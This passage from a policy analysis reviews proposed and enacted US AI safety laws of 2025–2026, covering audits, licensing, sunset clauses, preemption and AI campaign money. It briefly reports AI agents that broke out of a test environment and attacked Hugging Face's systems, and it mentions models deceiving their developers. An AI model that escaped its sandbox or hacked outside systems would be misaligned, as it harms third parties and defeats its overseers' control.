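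Hawley and Blumenthal proposed another bill in September 2025, this time for compulsory testing. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing program in the Department of Energy to supply Congress with "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for later oversight. Developers could not deploy a covered system without complying with the program, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day, according to a summary by ObjectSecurity, a security company. The program was closer to a compulsory examination than to a license because its purpose was to collect evidence for future rules. The bill also shows that some senators wanted to make release conditional on federal testing well before the security incidents of 2026.

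### How New York gave up its ban on unsafe releases

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, went further than disclosure. It would have barred a large developer from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, broadly 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The state could have sued a company that released such a model, but companies would not have needed the state's approval before release.

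Governor Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace the whole bill with a nearly verbatim copy of California's SB 53. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* describes an initial stalemate in which the governor treated her text as a best offer and legislators could not accept it. The two sides eventually agreed to start from the California text and strengthen parts of it.

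| | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Barred | Not barred | Not barred |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

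Under the amended law, the 72 hours start when a company has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, so it can't wait to be certain before reporting. Developers must also explain in detail how they "handle" risks, whereas Hochul's version would have let them explain how they "approach" risks.

According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees from large developers, will supervise the law. The office can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, so New York could later demand more information without another vote in the legislature. The office could not use that power to restore the ban on unsafe releases.

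Accounts differ on whether New York dropped an audit requirement from its law. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that the state first passed one and then "quietly stripped" it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. City & State's account of the negotiations doesn't list an audit among the provisions that legislators lost. The final law does not seem to require an audit, since Morrison Foerster's detailed summary lists no such requirement. Large developers must explain how they use outside assessors, as they must in California.

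Concern for start-ups can't explain most of this, since legislators could have kept the ban for companies above the new revenue threshold. Matching California's text is easier to justify, because companies can follow one set of procedures in both states. But it also allows a company that has softened California's law to benefit again in the second state.

The bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, also made a capture accusation, telling City & State that legislators had fought back against "tech and venture capital trying to literally write their own AI safety laws". He used the charge to argue that New York needed something stronger, whereas Sacks had used it against California's law.

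### Illinois and the first compulsory audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow them. It takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin in 2028. California's legislators considered requiring annual audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement.

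OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois bill. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, Chamber of Progress and TechNet opposed it. Their main argument, according to the NYU center, was that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, accepted methods or agreed safety standards. The center considered this weak because the delay until 2028 gives everyone time to prepare and a legal requirement would create demand for auditors. The House passed the bill unanimously, and five senators voted against it.

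The majority was so large that the two companies' support was probably not needed for passage. But their support may have helped produce that majority, because a legislator who worries about driving away industry will find it easier to vote for audits that two of the leading companies accept. The timing also helped. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates a remarkable shift in the policy debate to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented hacking abilities.

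The companies accepted a fairly modest audit, which checks whether a developer has kept its own promises, not whether the promises are adequate or the model is safe. If a company promises that two outside laboratories will test every model for help with biological weapons before release, and only one does, the company fails its audit. A competitor that promises only to consider outside advice can skip the tests and pass. The NYU center quotes a real example of such wording, "we may also solicit external expert input", and says nobody can meaningfully audit it.

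This kind of audit therefore gives companies a reason to make vague promises unless someone sets minimum requirements for the frameworks. It also costs little extra for a company that already publishes a framework and hires outside testers. That fits the charge that companies support only rules that barely constrain them. But the audit's narrow scope also has a technical reason, since experts still disagree about which safety benchmarks an auditor should use. To show that OpenAI or Anthropic had narrowed the audit, a critic would need an earlier draft that included a broader audit and evidence that the company had asked for the change.

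### The FRONTIER Act: licenses for the checkers

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, addressed vague frameworks by giving the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to set minimum requirements for them. Large developers would then need an annual audit similar to the one in Illinois, and neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other.

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a federally licensed private body. It would judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough, which an Illinois auditor doesn't do. It could see unredacted records at any time. The government would license verifiers rather than models, so a newcomer would not have to wait for official permission before a release.

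Under the US House of Representatives text, a model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and estimates a 1 percent chance that it will contribute to a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would pass. At 6 percent, the expected loss would be $60 billion, and the model would fail. Nobody can estimate such probabilities well, and developers would have a strong incentive to overstate the benefits.

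The developer would choose the verifier, which creates a conflict of interest. A verifier with three clients that each pay $10 million a year would lose a third of its revenue if one left. The bill would require verifiers to show that they were independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding. A verifier could lose its license if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. That exception gives verifiers a reason to put their warnings in writing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers remained independent.

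Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes this model, argued in a statement on Capitol Releases that nobody can write perfect rules for a technology that changes so fast. He would rather have "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition might improve their methods, but verifiers could also compete by being lenient, as critics feared of Anthropic's leaked draft.

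Khan questions the need for a private market at all. Writing about OpenAI's June 2026 plan, which also relied on private assessors, Khan pointed out that government testing might be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier labs. But the government would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. If it lacked them, developers would face long delays or superficial tests, and delays would probably hurt newcomers more than established labs.

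Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary, but not the verifier, could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after a new written finding. The Office of Rep. Trahan explains that a developer could demand an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Anthropic's draft would have required the department to persuade a court before it could block anything.

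The word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a large disaster. Under a literal reading, a risk could be "present" today even if the disaster were years away. A court might insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but companies and safety advocates should both want Congress to clarify the definition.

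The penalties would be much higher than in the states. Breaking the transparency or verification rules would cost up to $1 million per violation per day, and defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million per day.

The bill would also limit the government's existing powers by making emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Trump administration followed no such procedure when it effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026. Under the bill, it would have needed a stated basis, a time limit and, eventually, a written finding. The clause also conflicts with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let a different department, Homeland Security, order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

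### Approval before release returns

Stronger proposals followed in the first week of December. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released their draft text on December 2, and Senator Schiff announced the MONITOR Act a day later, according to Beyer's and Schiff's press releases on Targeted News Service. By then Trahan had also revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues compare the three proposals, and most of the December details in the table come from their account.

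| | FRONTIER Act, July | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses models or safeguards | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No federal approval | No binding federal safety standards | Federal approval | Must meet federal safety standards |
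| Power to stop a model | Temporary emergency orders | Government can block dangerous models | Government can refuse approval | Commerce Secretary can block release or issue emergency orders |
| Sponsors | Both parties | Democrats | Democrats | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| Stage reached | Introduced July 23 | Introduced, with no vote | Introduced, with no vote | Discussion draft |

The MONITOR Act would create the kind of licensing system that Altman suggested in 2023. Schiff had already called for legislation in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), where he welcomed the biggest companies' calls for regulation. He particularly liked the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies, which Amodei had just promised to allow at Anthropic, but he wanted the law to require them everywhere. The Act would constrain Anthropic too,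 even if a critic could say that it would impose Anthropic's practice on its rivals. Anthropic controls what it promises voluntarily, but under the Act the government could refuse to let it release a model.

A license exposes newcomers to the delays Sacks warned about when he spoke of a "DMV for AI". But it should be compared with what the Trump administration already does, which Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalize. If companies already need informal approval, a law could help newcomers by setting deadlines, published criteria and a right of appeal. Informal approval tends to favor firms whose executives can reach the right official. But a new administration could drop an informal practice immediately, while a licensing law would stay in force until Congress changed it.

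Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models both before companies used them internally and before they released them. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If such a law had been in force in July 2026, Hugging Face might have had a claim against OpenAI for the attack by OpenAI's agents, even though OpenAI had not told them to attack.

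The draft is also the first of these bills to deal directly with the speed of AI progress. The Commerce Department's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could limit how fast companies' models grew in capability, or limit the inputs used to develop them. The center could also require "meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

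Whether growth limits would entrench the leading companies depends on how the center designed them. Suppose the leader scores 100 on a capability measure and a challenger scores 80. If both were limited to improving by 10 percent a year and grew at that limit, they would reach 110 and 88 after one year, and the challenger would never catch up. The challenger could catch up if the limit applied only to models that scored above 100.

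Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, though the emergency powers would begin almost at once. Even if Congress had passed the draft on the day it was released, most of its rules would not have taken effect until June 2028.

### What made stronger proposals possible

The sponsors cite the summer's security incidents as a reason to act. In the statement accompanying their November outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Beyer pointed to recent incidents and warnings from experts. Some of the provisions match these events, even though politicians often use a crisis to promote a bill they wanted anyway. The attack on Hugging Face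 happened during a test, so a law that applied only from release would have missed it. The SAFE AI Act also covers internal use.

The attack also exposed a gap in the disclosure laws. California counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An attack that damaged computers but hurt nobody would be reportable only if it met another part of the definition, for instance if the model deceived its developer in a way that increased catastrophic risk. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require a report on any loss of control.

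Congress reacted quickly. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presents the July kill switch bill as a response to the attack. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that by mid-September Senator John Kennedy was preparing a similar bill and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

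But the rise began before the July attack. The Illinois legislature had already voted to require audits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) shows that Obernolte and Trahan had published the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act by June 4, when a safety group complained that it did too little. Bullock's explanation, that Mythos changed minds in April, fits these dates better. The incidents better explain what came later, such as the demand for tests before internal use.

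Even then, they don't explain everything. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September, after the attack, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state laws. By December, none of the three leading proposals overrode stronger state laws. In between, safety advocates had attacked Anthropic's leaked draft and Democrats had won the midterm elections. Either event could have encouraged sponsors to ask for more.

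The administration's own conduct probably also made licensing easier to propose. It had forced models off the market in June, so a senator who proposes approval before release now has a precedent. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, also set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. That deadline is at least a year earlier than Illinois requires, and it weakens the trade associations' claim that audits are premature, though auditors who start work in a hurry may not be very good.

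Warnings from inside the companies gave supporters another argument. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a coalition letter to the Senate that cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" alongside the summer's incidents (ARI 2026). Such warnings are harder to dismiss as marketing, because an employee who owns shares would normally lose money if a regulator delayed the company's products. Critics could still allege capture, since those shares might also gain if a rule hurt competitors. The incidents are better evidence because an intrusion into another company's computers is a fact regardless of anyone's motives.

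Sacks repeated the capture accusation in July, August and September 2026, while the proposals were becoming stronger. His version seems to have become less effective at keeping strong measures out of bills, and other people were using a different version to demand them. The ARI letter called for "the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards, because companies could not be trusted to write their own rules. Jacobs used nearly the same argument for the SAFE AI Act. Distrust of the companies was an argument against licensing in 2023, and by late 2026 it was also an argument for government evaluators.

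This change is easier to see in proposals than in laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Around the same time, senators told The Next Web they did not expect the Kennedy, Sanders or Hawley proposals to advance. The December bills also have less Republican support than the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte led that version but has not formally joined the new one, although Trahan says they are still talking. Sponsors who don't have to satisfy the other party can write a stronger bill, but it may be harder to pass.

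When the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, any bill that has not passed will lapse, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Meanwhile, California lawmakers introduced a package on December 7 that would temporarily ban self-improving AI and require plans for shutting down unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

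## Sunset clauses and preemption that expires

If Congress passes an AI safety law in 2027, later Congresses will find it hard to repeal, even if companies have captured it. With a sunset clause, the companies that gained from the law would have to win another vote to keep it. Congress can also put an end date on preemption alone. The main bipartisan AI proposal in the House had such a date in June 2026, but its sponsors had removed the date by July.

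### Why an end date might defeat capture

Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Suppose 45 senators support a rule that protects a few companies and 55 oppose it. A permanent rule would survive because its opponents are five votes short of repealing it, but a rule with an end date would lapse because its supporters are 15 votes short of renewing it.

The same arithmetic works against good rules. A safety test with 55 supporters would survive if the law were permanent, but would expire if it had a sunset date. An end date helps whoever prefers what comes after the rule, which could be a start-up hoping to enter the market or an incumbent hoping to be rid of its auditors.

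Renewal also gives lobbyists another chance to influence the law. Rebecca Kysar, a tax law scholar, argued in *Lasting Legislation* (2011) that temporary laws let interest groups and legislators bargain over the same provision repeatedly. Large companies can afford to take part every time. The public may pay close attention to AI safety just after an accident but lose interest by the time the law comes up for renewal three years later.

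A safeguard can lapse even when almost everyone supports it. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend a federal program that set security standards for high-risk chemical plants. One senator blocked a quick vote, and the program expired.

Other disputes can also delay renewals. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted in June that this protection would expire at the end of the fiscal year unless Congress acted. According to Roll Call, a long-term renewal had stalled partly because of political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency.

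### The airline board and the state reviews

The political scientist Theodore Lowi proposed end dates for federal agencies in *The End of Liberalism* (1969). He thought Congress had given agencies vague powers, which they used to bargain with the groups they were supposed to regulate. Under his "tenure of statutes" act, the law that created each agency would have expired after five to ten years. He expected that as the expiry date approached, an agency's comfortable relations with its clients would come under public scrutiny.

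Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, after a campaign by the citizens' group Common Cause. By 1981, 36 states had one.

The best-known captured agency to close on a date set by law was the federal Civil Aeronautics Board. It decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares, and Stigler had used the airlines it regulated as an example of an industry closed to newcomers. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas escaped its control and charged much less. In the mid-1970s, flying from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost less than half as much as flying from Boston to Washington, a trip only slightly longer. Senator Edward Kennedy publicized such comparisons in 1975. Most of the large airlines wanted to keep the board.

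Alfred Kahn, an economist, became chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1977 and began loosening its rules. In 1978 Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act, which ended the board's control over routes at the end of 1981 and over fares a year later. The board closed at the end of 1984, and the Department of Transportation took over its remaining work.

The board closed because reformers had won a vote in Congress to deregulate the airlines, not because Congress failed to renew it. The closing date carried out that decision. The case shows that a captured agency can lose in Congress, but it gives little evidence about whether an automatic end date would have beaten the airlines sooner. The same act barred states from regulating airlines' fares, routes and services, and Congress put no end date on that ban.

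State reviews are a better test, because state legislatures had to decide repeatedly whether to keep an agency. The results were modest. In a 1990 survey, the political scientist Richard Kearney found that a dozen of the 36 states that had passed sunset laws had since repealed or suspended them, partly because the reviews took so much time and money.

Texas kept its law and has one of the more active programs. Its Sunset Advisory Commission reviews about 130 agencies, usually every 12 years. By the commission's own count, the state has abolished about 40 agencies since 1977 and moved or merged the work of about 50 others, and legislators have adopted roughly 80 percent of the commission's recommendations since 2001. These figures suggest that reviews change agencies more often than they end them, but they don't show how many of the changes mattered or would have happened anyway.

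Occupational licenses are a harder test for sunset clauses. They are also a good place to look for captured rules, because members of a profession often sit on the board that decides who may enter it. *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States* (Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons, 2015) found only eight cases in about 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. Some of these were later reversed, as in Alabama, which stopped licensing barbers in 1983 and started again 30 years later. Practitioners have a strong reason to defend their license at every review, while customers who pay slightly higher prices seldom attend.

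### Three provisions that could expire

An end date has different effects on a safety duty, an emergency power and a preemption clause. When a safety duty expires, companies can stop doing what it required unless another law covers the same conduct. This might spare small developers needless compliance costs, but it would also free incumbents from a requirement that is useful when applied to them.

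When an emergency order expires, a company can resume what the government had stopped. A short time limit guards against officials using the power to punish or favor companies, but the order may expire before anyone has fixed the model.

When preemption expires, states can regulate again. Unrepealed state laws would normally become enforceable, so the public may still have some protection. Expiry therefore threatens companies that want weak rules more than it does the public, and companies would again have to deal with several sets of rules.

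The table shows what would happen under the main provisions if legislators or officials did nothing.

| Provision | End date | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium on state AI laws | Ten years, cut to five in a compromise | States can regulate AI again |
| Great American AI Act, preemption | Three years after enactment | States can again regulate how companies develop models |
| Great American AI Act, transparency duties and audits | Three years after enactment | Federal duties end |
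| FRONTIER Act (July), preemption | None | Preemption continues |
| FRONTIER Act (July), emergency orders | 45 days if provisional, 90 days if final | The restriction ends |
| Hawley-Blumenthal testing program | Seven years after enactment | Testing ends |
| California's SB 53 | None, but yearly recommendations | The law continues unchanged |

The seven-year limit suits the Hawley-Blumenthal program, which was meant to collect evidence for later rules. The limit would work less well if Congress had not agreed on permanent rules before the program expired, because companies would no longer have to submit their models for testing.

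### From a ten-year moratorium to a three-year limit

In May 2025, House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in their race with China. Ten years was a long time for this technology, since ChatGPT was then less than three years old. The moratorium included no federal safety duties to replace the state laws.

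Senator Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, tied the moratorium to federal broadband money so that it could pass as part of the budget with a simple majority. A five-year compromise then replaced the ten-year version, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Cruz had negotiated it with Senator Marsha Blackburn, who wanted exemptions for laws protecting children and artists. Blackburn soon withdrew her support, saying the compromise could let big technology companies keep exploiting children, artists and conservatives. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

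The opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because Cruz also voted for removal once it was clear he had lost. Blackburn's complaint was a version of the charge that companies benefit from having no rules, so a capture accusation did help defeat preemption. But the accusation doesn't explain the five-year limit, which Cruz offered to win votes.

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a narrower version, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating" how companies develop AI models, but only for three years. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and general laws such as product liability would still have applied. Bullock describes the draft as a trade. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption, and he accepted federal safety duties in return for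 that support.

The office of Trahan, the Democrat who agreed, says in *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) that the three-year limit would keep Congress involved by "forcing" legislators to look again at court cases and changes in the technology. The document doesn't mention capture. The limit may also have made preemption easier for Democrats to accept, but Trahan's office doesn't claim that either.

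Concern for small companies does appear in the document, as a reason for preemption. California's AB 2013 requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office said that preempting it would relieve start-ups and open-source developers, because the federal reporting duties would apply only to frontier companies. AB 2013 is a fair example of a state law that also burdens newcomers, but that supports ending this one law more than freezing all state rules about model development.

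The safety duties would have expired as well. DLA Piper notes that the transparency and audit sections both had three-year limits. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found the same limit on the federal testing center and called the planned wind-down perhaps the greatest concern about the bill. Cato also worried that licensing auditors could lead to regulatory capture, which is a reason to favor an end date, but it cared more about giving companies a stable set of rules.

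A hypothetical timeline illustrates Cato's concern. If Congress had passed the draft in January 2027, the first audits would have been due a year later, and then every six months until January 2030. An auditing firm would have had to hire experts and obtain a license for a market that might last only two years. The testing center's first yearly advice on updating the law's definitions would have been due by January 2028, so Congress would have had little experience to draw on before deciding on renewal.

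### Who would have gained from the three-year limit

Groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He said the draft would turn the current minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum, Roll Call reports.

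Bullock thought that blocking future state laws mattered more than displacing existing ones. Preemption with a three-year limit would still have stopped states from acting in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when he expected AI risks to grow and stronger state laws to become politically possible. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos had changed the debate within weeks, so three years without new state laws could be harmful.

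The clause might also have reached further than its wording suggests. Bullock expected courts to consider what a state law did in practice, not just what it claimed to regulate. If a state banned chatbots that gave dangerous advice to children, and a company could comply only by retraining its model, a court might decide that the ban regulated model development and was preempted. Bullock cites a case in which the Supreme Court treated California's ban on selling certain meat as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow states to give.

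He also worried that the draft could lock in the rules of 2026 indefinitely. An end date is supposed to prevent that, but temporary preemption has become permanent before. In 1998, Congress barred states for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access, then extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016.

Under the Great American AI Act, the federal duties and the preemption of state laws would have expired together, which would have given both sides some bargaining power. Companies that wanted a single national standard would have needed a renewal, and so would safety groups that preferred the federal audits to the state laws. Without a renewal, California, New York and Illinois could have enforced their own laws again, so the outcome of the negotiations would have depended on which side disliked those laws more.

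### The July bill drops the end date

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. Neither the preemption clause nor the safety duties in *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) have an end date. The clause is narrower than the draft's and covers disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. According to Capitol Releases, the sponsors narrowed it during seven weeks of feedback.

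The public record doesn't show who asked the sponsors to remove the three-year limit. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), they said they wanted a uniform standard instead of a patchwork of state rules. That explains why they wanted preemption, and perhaps why they wanted it to last, but they didn't discuss removing the limit. Cato had complained about the limit in June, but that doesn't prove it influenced them.

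The July version would have preempted less state law than the June draft, but for longer. Texas's rules on AI that produces sexual images of children, which Bullock thought the June draft would preempt, would probably have survived. New York might also have been able to restore its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, because the July clause doesn't clearly cover such a ban. But a state that wanted to require stricter audits in 2035 would have needed Congress to change the law first.

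The clause forbids states to impose "new substantive obligations", which could mean that duties already in force are unaffected. But the Office of Rep. Trahan says the clause is aimed at the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois. A court would have to decide how much weight to give the word "new".

The bill's effect on small developers is also uncertain. Its incident-reporting duties apply only to developers of models above 10^26 operations, but its preemption clause covers incidents involving "an AI model" of any size. Read literally, the clause would stop California from requiring a small laboratory to report a dangerous incident, even though federal law wouldn't require a report either. California's legislators had said they might need to regulate smaller developers later. A permanent clause would make that harder, while an end date would at least limit the damage from poor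 drafting.

If Congress leaves stronger state laws in place, as the three leading bills of December 2026 would, an end date for preemption matters much less, because states can add to the federal rules at any time. Companies would then lose the uniform standard that the July sponsors promised them, and some may ask for preemption again as a condition of supporting a bill.

### Emergency orders with short limits

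The July bill limited emergency orders against dangerous models to 45 days if provisional and 90 days if final, but the Secretary of Commerce could renew a final order any number of times. To keep a model off the market for a full year, the Secretary would have to make at least four written findings, one for the final order and three for renewals.

The Secretary could not avoid this by issuing successive provisional orders on the same facts. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days, and the Secretary would have to publish final orders and renewals, with secrets redacted.

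These limits differ from an ordinary sunset clause because the Secretary, not Congress, decides whether to renew a restriction. That makes renewal quicker in a real emergency, but it also means a company's lobbyists would have to persuade only one official to let the restriction lapse, and could try every three months. The power to issue orders would itself be permanent.

The 45- and 90-day limits make most sense as protection against arbitrary government action, an obvious concern after the administration forced two Anthropic models off the market in June. The sponsors' public statements don't give capture as a reason for the limits. They would protect a newcomer as much as an incumbent, and perhaps more, since a start-up with one model could go bankrupt during a long suspension.

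### Review without expiry

California chose regular reviews instead of an end date for SB 53. Mintz's *Charting the Future of AI Governance* (2025) notes that the law requires annual recommendations for updating it, which have no effect unless legislators act on them. SB 53 also stops cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and that preemption has no end date.

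A scheduled review keeps a useful safeguard from disappearing because of a missed deadline or an unrelated dispute, but legislators can ignore the review. If it finds that companies have captured a rule, publishing that finding in a report may embarrass them, but they still only have to block one bill to keep the rule.

Adjustable thresholds are quicker than sunset clauses because an agency can change them without waiting for the legislature. But they can't correct a weak audit or an overly broad preemption clause. The FRONTIER Act would also let the agency raise thresholds but not lower them, and an increase made to please the industry would not expire.

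Congress could combine these tools by making the safety duties permanent, reviewing them every year, and letting only the preemption expire. The public would keep its federal protections if Congress deadlocked, while companies that wanted a national standard would have to go back to Congress and offer something in return.

In 1996, Congress preempted several kinds of state credit reporting law until January 2004, while the main federal duties continued without an end date. As the deadline approached, lenders wanted an extension and consumer groups wanted stronger protections. In December 2003, Congress made the preemption permanent but also gave Americans free annual credit reports and new safeguards against identity theft. The end date gave consumer groups bargaining power that they lost once the preemption became permanent.

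## Coalitions, campaign money and public opinion

A company's support could help an AI safety bill by reassuring legislators, or hurt it by giving opponents a reason to call the bill regulatory capture. In 2026 AI executives and investors spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional elections, some to support regulation and some to stop it. The election results are limited evidence of either effect, because many other things influenced the same races.

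### Who was on each side

The table shows where the main groups outside government stood when senators discussed licenses in 2023, during the fight over SB 1047 in 2024, and near the end of 2026.

| Group | 2023 | 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety groups | The Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models | Sponsored SB 1047 | Wanted binding federal standards; many attacked Anthropic's draft bill |
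| OpenAI | Altman proposed federal licenses | Opposed SB 1047 | Had endorsed audits in Illinois and published a plan for a federal law |
| Anthropic | Asked regulators what safety coordination was legal | Cautiously favorable to SB 1047, without endorsing it | Had endorsed SB 53 and the Illinois audits |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Andreessen warned of a government-protected cartel | Opposed SB 1047 | Its founders were funding a campaign for one federal framework |
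| Start-ups and open-source developers | Mistral fought duties in the EU's AI Act | Y Combinator opposed SB 1047; several small AI companies supported it | Replit and others had opposed restrictions on open weights |
| Unions and consumer groups | Hollywood writers went on strike, partly over AI | A state union council supported SB 1047 | Labor groups had opposed the Great American AI Act |

OpenAI and Anthropic changed their positions the most. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047, it called frontier models a federal matter, but two years later it endorsed a state law.

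Anthropic moved toward stricter rules, at least in public. It endorsed SB 53 because the bill relied on disclosure, but in July 2026 it wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" when models improve so quickly (Anthropic, 2026). It wanted governments to be able to slow or block models that posed a serious risk of catastrophe. Some of Anthropic's allies turned against it in October, when they saw how hard its draft bill would make it to block any model.

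Republicans have disagreed among themselves throughout. Senator Hawley, from the party's populist wing, has wanted federal licensing or compulsory testing since 2023, while Senator Cruz and David Sacks want few new rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn changed sides in 2025, abandoning her compromise with Cruz on state AI laws out of concern for children and artists. Public First Action, a group that Anthropic helps fund, supported her run for governor of Tennessee, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026).

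The deregulatory wing had less money in the primaries than it had advertised. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reports that the Innovation Council's much-publicized spending did not arrive in time.

### The two campaign networks

Most of the AI money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It wants a single federal framework that overrides stricter state laws.

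Nearly all of Leading the Future's money came from four people. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's campaign finance tracker, reports that the network raised $80.8 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave a combined $25 million. The network spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans, $10.6 million supporting Democrats, and $8.2 million opposing one Democrat, Alex Bores.

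A rival network, Public First, formed a few months later to support candidates who favor stronger safeguards. Its parent is Public First Action, a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic gave the non-profit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic says neither donation can be used to influence an election. But a non-profit that receives $20 million for public education can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

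By the end of September, Public First Action had passed about $24 million to its three super PACs, according to the donor lists in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, *Defending Our Values PAC* and *Public First* (all 2026). If Anthropic's restriction held, all of that money came from donors the public can't identify. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticizes the network for this.

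The donors to Leading the Future's affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, are also undisclosed. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

Anthropic employees also gave to Public First's super PACs as individuals. Citation Needed's *Public First* counts $3.15 million from them, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. Transformer's lists show smaller gifts from people at Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, so a company's position doesn't always match its employees' views. The OpenAI employee gave $5,000, compared with the Brockmans' $25 million.

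### Alex Bores's race

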